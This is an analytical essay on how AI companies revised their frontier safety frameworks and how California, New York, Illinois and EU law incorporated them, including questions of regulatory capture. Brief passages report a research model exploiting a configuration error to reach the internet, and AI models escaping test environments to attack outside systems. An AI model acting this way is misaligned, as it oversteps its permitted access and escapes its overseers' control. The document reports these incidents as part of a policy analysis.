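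Much of the original pledge had gone sixteen months before the public dispute, earlier than most of the argument implied. Zhu found that version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced that sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures instead. Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's explanation. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training if security was inadequate, which Anthropic removed in 2026.

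GovAI's analysts at first disliked version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and preferred an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. Retaining the promise and relying on the competitor clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

They still thought Anthropic had given up too much. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas admitting to unacceptable risk in a report and then justifying the model's release probably would not. They suggested the company could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. They also argued that if acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Finally, they feared that others would use the revision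 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

### Revisions since February 2026

The later revisions do not clearly confirm that fear. In April, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. But it also strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened, and added 57 new ones. Google DeepMind strengthened more than it weakened in the same month. Naver's and xAI's summer revisions mostly weakened commitments, though nothing in the comparison indicates that either was following Anthropic. Anthropic's next version, 3.1, weakened four commitments and added one.

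OpenAI has changed its practice more than its framework. In August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the framework describes (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed.

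In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, staff use and public release. A model can advance between these stages only after a review has cleared both the model and its protections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It had held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards.

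The post describes current practice, and the framework's April 2025 text remained in place. These measures appear stricter than a comparison of OpenAI's two framework versions would suggest. Anthropic's training delay that month likewise went beyond what its loosened policy required. Companies therefore do not always weaken their practice when they weaken their frameworks. But if a company has described a practice only in a blog post, it can abandon that practice without publishing a revision, and outsiders would have no earlier commitment to compare its conduct with.

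### Learning or erosion

Karnofsky calls version 3.0 a case of learning from design flaws, while critics see it as proof that competition weakens promises. Both can be right, depending on what the company learned. If it learned that a danger is smaller than it thought, loosening the rule does the public little harm. But if it learned that a promise is more burdensome than it thought, loosening the rule reduces the public's protection against a danger that is as large as before, even though the company's reasons may be entirely sincere.

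The reasons Anthropic gave in February were mostly about cost and feasibility. It did not argue that stolen model weights had become less dangerous, and it still recommends the stronger security for the industry as a whole. The change to its own security commitment therefore looks like erosion, even if keeping the commitment would have been a mistake. The new reports are better evidence of learning, since Anthropic based them on a document it had found useful in 2025. GovAI found no explanation in the policy for the removal of cyberattacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether that change reflects erosion or learning.

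Telling erosion from learning more reliably would take a fuller record than any company publishes. Current laws allow companies to explain a revision only in general terms. Zhu proposes that they list every material change and say whether it loosened or tightened the rules. The list would be more useful if it also gave the evidence behind each change and showed how close the company's best models were to the old threshold. If companies mostly loosened rules that were about to bind them, erosion would be the more likely explanation. The case for learning would be stronger if they also loosened rules that were nowhere near binding, and tightened others when tests revealed new dangers.

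Old versions would also have to stay public. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of its separate compliance framework, so readers cannot check its summary of the changes against them. Companies could also keep testing new models against retired thresholds. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company had to make the case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since dropped that threshold. If it continued to report whether its models had reached it, outsiders could see when the old rule would have applied.

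## How laws took up the frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California can fine a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. New York will enforce a similar law from January 2027, and Illinois will require frameworks from January 2028. The EU began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models in August 2026, and a framework is part of the standard way to comply with them. In each place, lawmakers decided what a framework must cover and left companies to write most of the content.

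### What lawmakers fixed and what they left open

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature itself defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts far higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

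The company must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. While the bill was before the legislature, a California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for these plans.

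The ten topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover do not include conditions under which the developer would stop. A developer must describe how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't have to name any result that would prevent the release. Most of the frameworks METR compared do include such conditions, so on this point SB 53 requires less than many companies had already promised.

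SB 53 also creates duties outside the framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. The act protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework.

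New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version banned developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. It closely tracks California's act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million rather than $10 million, and a later one $3 million rather than $30 million.

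New York kept some additions of its own. The amended text requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and may require companies to send it their frameworks. Over time, that office could demand more precision than California does.

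Illinois uses the same ten topics and is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

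Companies lose some of the control they have under METR's 2026 agreements, which often let a company veto a finding. But the developer still selects and pays its auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, but not whether the framework's thresholds are low enough. Michael Power similarly describes auditors who check an organisation's control systems rather than the underlying work.

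The EU's AI Act instead sets broad duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the Code and comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework in which it defines and justifies its own risk tiers, describes the safeguards each tier would require, and forecasts when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached.

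Under the Code, the company writes the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If a model fails them, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. This is something like the stopping condition that SB 53 lacks, although the company decides when it applies.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law fixes | Kinds of risk to cover, steps of assessment, a "state-of-the-art" standard | Definition of catastrophic risk, ten topics | As California, but the company must describe the topics "in detail" | As California, plus an annual outside audit |
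| What the company writes | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards | Thresholds and safeguards | Thresholds and safeguards | Thresholds and safeguards |
| Who receives the framework | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public; a state office may also require a copy | The public; the auditor sees it unredacted |
| What a revision requires | A changelog saying how and why the text changed | For material changes, the new text and a justification within 30 days | As California | As California |
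| Maximum penalty | For breaching the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would face a maximum fine of $600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue, for a single violation in California. Several violations would cost more, and bad publicity might cost more still, but the California fine alone gives a company that size little reason to delay a valuable product.

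To enforce its larger penalties, the EU needs officials who can challenge a company's reasoning. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. A regulator that cannot judge what is state of the art will find it hard to tell a company that its framework falls short.

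The state laws may have effects beyond their own states. Developers release the same models across the country, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts together as a de facto national standard. Legislative texts also refer to other jurisdictions' rules. For example, a separate Illinois bill would accept a developer's agreement to follow the EU's safety requirements as compliance with some of the bill's own requirements.

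### How employers shaped discrimination law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's studies of American employment law led her to develop the theory of legal endogeneity, the idea that organisations shape the meaning of the laws they must obey. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. Many employers responded with visible measures such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to study how such measures spread. She argued that they signalled compliance while leaving managers considerable freedom.

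*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces how grievance procedures acquired legal weight. Personnel specialists recommended them in professional journals as protection against lawsuits before courts had given that claim much support. Employers adopted them, and judges later began to treat them as a sign of fair treatment. The specialists' advice became largely correct because so many employers had followed it. In two cases in 1998, the US Supreme Court allowed employers a defence against some claims of harassment by a supervisor. The employer had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

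*When Organizations Rule*, a later study by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), examined how judges treated such procedures in a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges showed deference when they inferred fair treatment from the existence of a policy or procedure without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the employee had little power, and when the claim required the judge to decide something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

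The study has limits, since most disputes never produce a written opinion and some of the procedures that judges accepted may have been fair. But it documents that courts changed how they understood compliance without any legislature having voted for the change.

### What the theory predicts for SB 53

If SB 53 follows the same course, companies and their lawyers will be the first to define its vague terms in practice. Officials will then come to treat a well-written framework as evidence of care, without testing whether the safeguards work. Conditions favour this even more than in employment law, because a judge cannot observe the probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, and few outsiders have enough access to contradict a developer's account.

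The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination whether or not an employer had a grievance procedure, and what employers did later shaped how the ban was understood. SB 53, by contrast, has no general ban on releasing a dangerous model. The legislature required each company to comply with its own framework, so company practice shaped the law from the start, without judges having to defer to it.

In the act's findings, the legislature states that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice", but that some developers' reporting was inadequate. New York's legislature repeated the passage almost word for word. The first of the ten topics a framework must cover is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Developers can therefore influence the standard the law applies to them by changing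 what most of them do.

The law also influences the companies. Zhu found that Anthropic's separate compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, which is almost exactly the wording of SB 53. That is ordinary compliance and does not support the theory. Zhu's more relevant observation is that the act never defines a "material modification", so until a regulator or court does, each company decides for itself which changes need a justification. xAI, for example, published no explanation when it removed its limit on lying in June 2026, five months after the duty took effect. Whether that broke the law depends partly on whether the change was material and on which document xAI treats as its framework under the act.

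The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and chose the reading under which it had complied, shows how Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity could be tested. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could bring such a case, and a judge could choose a different reading. If the judge accepted OpenAI's reading because the company wrote the text and other companies read theirs similarly, that would be legal endogeneity. If the judge examined the text and the risk independently, that would be evidence against the theory. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, whereas Edelman and her colleagues studied 35 years of court opinions.

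The act may also make frameworks vaguer, because a company can be fined for breaking a precise promise, while a breach of a promise to "consider" a safeguard is much harder to prove. A careful lawyer would therefore advise a client to promise less. A separate legal document can also be narrower than the version the public knows, as OpenAI's is on one cyber tier, though that difference may have another explanation.

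### Why these bills passed

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Opponents called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 passed without that requirement or the attorney general's power to write rules.

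*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern in nine texts: six state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency law that Anthropic proposed. All nine have companies write and publish a safety framework and assess and reduce their models' risks. They differ in which companies, models and harms they cover. CSIS concludes that modest bills close to industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. For example, California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped it from the RAISE Act.

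The finding fits legal endogeneity, since a bill that requires what companies already do should meet less resistance. But it rests on only six bills. By the summer of 2026, three had passed, two were pending, and Newsom had vetoed one. Illinois passed its law with the audit requirement intact, so a law can require more than companies already do. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, also required developers to write a safety protocol, so the disagreement was over what else the state should demand, not over frameworks themselves.

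CSIS explains the similarity as "coevolution", in which companies and governments influenced each other through the same small group of people. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the EU Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another and co-wrote the expert report that California used as the basis for SB 53. Mostly the same companies commented on the drafts in California and the EU.

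This account is more plausible than one in which companies dictated the text, but it understates how early the companies acted. CSIS describes President Biden's October 2023 executive order as the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, but Anthropic had published its policy six weeks earlier. The computing threshold in the state laws comes from the order, and the kind of document those laws require comes from the company frameworks.

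CSIS calls the result an emerging consensus. But the people who agree belong to one network, and they agree on the measures least likely to provoke opposition, so their agreement is weak evidence that those measures are enough. CSIS partly concedes this by describing the most widely accepted measures as the least that everyone involved could agree to.

### Hardened promises or company-written rules

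Supporters of SB 53 see it as turning voluntary promises into obligations. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the bill's framework requirement in July 2025. It said the bill would codify commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made, so that all large developers would face the same rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of corporate commitments into accountability that others can monitor and enforce.

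Before 2026, a company could abandon its framework altogether. The law now requires large developers to have one, and they can be fined for false statements about their compliance with it. The law also covers harms much less serious than those OpenAI defines as severe. The EU Code overrides company choices more directly. It requires companies to address large-scale manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of risks three months before the Code came out.

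Companies can easily revise their frameworks, which supports the opposite reading, that they in effect wrote their own rules. SB 53 requires a company to keep a promise only for as long as the promise stays in the framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain level of capability without a particular safeguard, and a new model reaches that level before the safeguard is ready. The company can delete the promise, release the model, and publish the new text with a justification up to 30 days after the change. It would have to summarise its risk assessments at the time of release, so the change might not stay hidden for long. But the act gives officials no power to reject the justification.

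SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. That promise was in its voluntary policy, but even if it had been in the compliance framework, the company could have removed it by explaining why.

The two readings therefore apply to different things. The law now requires companies to have a framework and to be truthful about it. It does much less to bind them to the commitments inside, which they still write and can still withdraw. The EU goes further, since its officials can question whether a revised framework is still state of the art. How companies influenced the drafting is a separate matter, but legislatures might have borrowed from their documents even without lobbying, because nobody else had written anything comparable.

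### The case for trusting companies first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach. It argues that if governments write detailed rules too early, they may lock in methods that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules.

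On this view, leaving the thresholds to companies was a deliberate choice for an early stage. The argument is strongest where good tests do not exist. To fix a biological weapons threshold in 2025, for example, the legislature would have had to choose a number with almost no public evidence.

Verification is the weaker half of the approach, which relies mostly on trusting companies until the state can check their claims itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the act has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that the attorney general would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. Singer and colleagues call the act a first step and accept that California needs stronger evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to AI systems that could automate AI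 research.

The report's authors also show the overlap that CSIS described. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the expert group that first proposed "trust but verify" to California, and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works for the state office that receives companies' incident reports. Because of such moves, the people who designed the law, defend it, administer it and must obey it often share a background. This is normal in a small field and does not make the argument wrong.

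### When regulators relied on banks' own models

Banks have been through a longer version of this experiment. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Riskier loans need more. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, regulators set the risk weights. A typical company loan had a weight of 100%, and the minimum was 8% of the weighted total:

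minimum capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A bank with €100 million of such loans therefore needed €8 million of capital. The weights were crude, since a loan to a very safe company counted the same as one to a struggling company. Under the Basel II rules of 2004, large banks could instead use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default and put the estimates into the regulators' formula. If a bank's model halved the average weight to 50%, the bank needed only €4 million of capital and could lend or invest the other €4 million.

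This arrangement was stricter than SB 53 because supervisors had to approve each model, but the results were still poor. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks as they switched to their own models at different times. The banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The rules treated loans made under the new approach as safer than loans made under the old one, but the new loans defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

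Regulators responded by keeping the models and adding a limit that banks did not choose. Under the 2017 reforms, a bank can still benefit from a better model, but its models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. If the standard method gives €100 million, the bank has to count at least €72.5 million, so its minimum capital is €5.8 million rather than €4 million.

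The precedent suggests that approval by an expert regulator may not be enough when a company profits from a low estimate of its own risk. An AI developer has a similar incentive to find that its model is below a threshold. The two cases differ in the available evidence. Thousands of borrowers default every year, so researchers could check the banks' predictions and regulators could design a reasonable standard method. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, which makes a developer's estimate harder to refute and a government minimum harder to set.

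### Proposals for standards set by government

During 2026, California's government moved away from the idea that companies should write their own standards. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company's support for a stronger law is some evidence against the view that industry wants only rules it has written. The evidence is weaker if OpenAI already does what the new safeguards would require, because the burden would then fall mainly on its rivals.

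In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The order revived the "kill switch" idea from the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. As recently as June, CSIS had listed the kill switch among the ideas that had lost support. A series of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems had changed the politics. Strong bills may therefore have failed in 2024 and 2025 more because of the political conditions at the time than because of any lasting limit on what a legislature can pass.

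The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors without human input.

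California has already passed two laws that could support this. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, similar to the private auditors Ball proposed. The other sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

The recommendations would reverse SB 53's division of labour, but they are not yet law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Federal law could override whatever California passes. In March 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for a light national framework that would replace many state AI laws. Newsom instead wants Congress to treat California's rules as a minimum that states can add to.

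In late November, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds. As with California's plan, someone would have to choose the thresholds. A state without its own tests might borrow thresholds from company frameworks, and industry practice would then shape the new standards as it shaped SB 53. Officials could avoid this more easily for cyberattacks, where repeatable tests exist, than for biological weapons, where companies still hold most of the evidence.

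## Whose interests the frameworks serve

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU now rely on documents that AI companies write about themselves, so companies have an opportunity to shape the rules for their own benefit. The economist George Stigler thought that an industry usually acquires regulation that is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which quotes him, considers AI especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the bodies that oversee it. AI changes quickly, companies know much more about their models than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

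Ball points out that capture need not involve corruption. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, as well as AI companies, could try to use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition. Evidence of capture would have to show that companies changed the rules and that the public lost something as a result. Showing that companies like a rule is not enough, since a sensible rule may suit them too.

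### A study of corporate influence

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, catalogued the ways in which AI companies influence regulation. Their taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
- conflicting involvement, such as officials taking jobs with companies they used to oversee
- market influence, such as industry groups setting standards without other interested parties
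- evasion of the law, including contentious readings of it
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as sponsoring research or playing down harms

The study applied the taxonomy to 100 news articles. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection they had built while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers labelled each article separately and then settled their differences. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the first set and 170 in the Reuters set. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none.

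The most common categories were influence on public debate and evasion of the law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

These counts depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The labels also took a lot of judgement. Before discussing their choices, the two readers picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any regulation.

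They also give no separate figure for frontier safety. The legal evasion they found concerned antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, which have little to do with safety frameworks. Two of their mechanisms could apply to frameworks: standard-setting by industry groups and "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. But the argument for relying on voluntary industry pledges was among the less common ones in their articles. The study is reasonable evidence that AI companies try to influence regulation in many ways, but it provides little evidence about the frameworks, for which the drafting histories of particular rules are more useful.

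### How the EU Code and SB 53 changed in drafting

Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. They cite a 2025 article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris in Tech Policy Press. They note that industry took part in the drafting but do not name a company that asked for this change.

The change would suit companies, because assessing a model's effects on human rights is extra work and could produce embarrassing results. But the independent experts who led the drafting may have had other reasons, such as a lack of good tests. Attributing the change to lobbying would require the companies' comments on each draft and a record of who met the drafters. Birhane and colleagues also quote the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, which concluded from official documents that technology companies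 had sidelined concerns about discrimination in EU rules. That finding dates from 2023, before work on the Code began. Companies also did not get everything they wanted from the Code, since it covers large-scale manipulation and Meta refused to sign it.

The record for California's SB 53 is much fuller. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis dated 16 July, quotes at length from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated 11 September, lists changes lawmakers had since made "to address opposition concerns". The table matches the main changes with known requests.

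| Provision | After the July amendments | September version | What companies or trade groups had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | Removed | TechNet, a trade group, opposed audits in a different bill |
| Attorney general's power to redefine which developers the bill covers | Included | Replaced by a state department's recommendations | Trade groups objected to this power |
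| Content of frameworks | "Specific detail" | A description of the company's approach | Trade groups wanted more general disclosures |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | Trade groups did not want the bill to class contractors as employees |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | Trade groups wanted the bill to cover risky models from smaller developers |
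| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Trade groups wanted at least 60 days to correct a breach |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Trade groups wanted to remove "vague triggers" for reports |
| Federal rules as a substitute | No provision | A state office may accept equivalent federal rules | OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or international frameworks to count |

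Most of the changes went in the direction the trade groups wanted, but they did not always match the groups' requests. Lawmakers went further on contractors than the letter had asked, since the trade groups had suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would have protected both contractors and employees. Lawmakers did nearly the opposite of what the groups wanted on revenue. The $100 million figure had come from a proposal by Anthropic, and neither analysis explains who wanted to raise it.

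The San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener's staff who had requested particular edits, and they replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Wiener's communications director said the changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held discussions with TechNet. At an event that November, Wiener indicated that he could not recall key details, according to the newspaper's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

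Removing the audits was probably the most important change. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee had added them despite objections from the technology industry. The trade groups wrote their letter before that amendment, so it does not mention audits. But TechNet's *AB 1018 Sen Approps Coalition Oppose* (2025), an August letter about a bill on automated decisions, asked legislators to delete that bill's audits entirely. TechNet argued that the auditing industry barely existed and that companies could assess themselves. TechNet therefore plausibly opposed the audits in SB 53 too, but the letter does not prove that the group asked for their removal.

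Without audits, enforcement depends heavily on whistleblowers, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted. Yet lawmakers also narrowed whistleblower protections. The July version would have banned contracts that stopped outside risk assessors from reporting catastrophic dangers to the attorney general, but the September analysis describes protection only for certain employees. The earlier wording would have helped evaluators such as METR, which sign confidentiality agreements with developers.

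Companies also influenced SB 53 without asking for anything. In July the committee added a requirement that frameworks describe capability thresholds, explaining that thresholds were already "ubiquitous" and quoting Google's and OpenAI's safety documents as examples. This requirement strengthened the bill and remained in the final act. The committee also broadened the definition of catastrophe, from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Nearly all the changes after July, however, favoured companies.

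### People who move between companies, institutes and government

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, includes notes on where its contributors work now. Of its 13 writers and five advisers, six had moved since doing the work:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went from Carnegie to Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, an adviser, went from a think tank to OpenAI.
- Michael Chen went from Oxford to the California office that receives companies' incident reports.
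- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. It was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky worked there when he helped to design the first frameworks.
- Marta Ziosi went from Oxford to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute.

These moves are further evidence that companies, funders, researchers and the state share a small group of specialists, but they do not show that anyone changed a recommendation to please a future employer. The notes indicate that Cuéllar and Ball did their work on the report before they moved, and the report discloses the moves, so readers can judge for themselves.

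Cuéllar, who later joined an AI company, co-led an expert group that recommended independent assessment of AI models. Lawmakers added audits to SB 53 partly because of that recommendation, then removed them. On this point, he had supported more outside scrutiny than the final law required, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that he favoured AI companies' interests.

People who might want to work for an AI company may avoid proposals that would make them unwelcome there. This influence is less direct and harder to rule out, because it would leave no trace in any document. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on private regulators for AI, warns that regulators and companies that hire from the same pool can develop "group-think" about what the risks are. They could then sincerely agree on a list of dangers that happens to suit the industry. Researchers could test for this by comparing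 the recommendations of specialists who later joined companies with those of similar specialists who did not.

A financial stake is stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than a change of job, because an official who owns shares in a company can profit from a decision while still in office. In their articles, Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases of movement between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of these cases, officials held stakes in companies while in office. The Carnegie notes list employers but not investments, so readers cannot tell from them whether any contributor had such a conflict.

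### The harms that frameworks leave out

Most frameworks leave out discrimination, job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies, and harm from ordinary use, such as invasions of privacy or bad medical advice. The California committee's July analysis said several of these harms, including bias and job losses, had already happened, and called loss of human control over AI a "less-established" risk. SB 53 covers loss of control and leaves the established harms to other laws.

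The act's definition of catastrophe excludes very large harms if they build up gradually. If employers used an AI model to screen job applications and it unfairly rejected 100,000 people who each lost $20,000 in pay, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the act's threshold for damage. But the loss would come from many separate decisions and involve no weapon, cyberattack, crime or escape from control. A developer could follow its framework fully without looking for this problem.

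Some of the groups most likely to have added such harms took part in the debate on SB 53. The bill's supporters included SEIU California, a trade union; Oakland Privacy, a campaign group; and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. SB 53 gave labour representatives and consumer advocates seats on a body that would plan a public computing cluster, but no role in the companies' frameworks. Birhane and colleagues point to a national example, the People's AI Action Plan, which labour, consumer and environmental justice groups launched in 2025 as an alternative to the White House's plan.

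Critics object that defining safety as preventing catastrophe narrows the debate, and Wang's essay on the word "safety" and Star's work on standards both support this concern. Money, staff and tests go to the dangers the frameworks list. Defenders can reply that the narrow scope made agreement possible, because people who disagree about discrimination or labour law can still agree that an AI model should not help anyone build a biological weapon.

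SB 53's lighter duties explain its broad support better than its narrow focus on catastrophes does, though that focus may have helped it to pass. Its supporters ranged from trade unions to Anthropic, and it passed by 57 votes to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. SB 1047 also concentrated on catastrophes, but 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition before Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, Newsom complained that the bill did not consider whether people were using AI for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

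Defenders can also reply that other laws cover the remaining harms, which is partly true. Employers cannot discriminate, with or without software. In 2025 California also passed AB 316, which stops businesses from escaping blame by arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (Mithani, 2025) lists companion chatbots among the subjects of that year's bills. California's legislators could therefore work on catastrophes and everyday harms in the same session.

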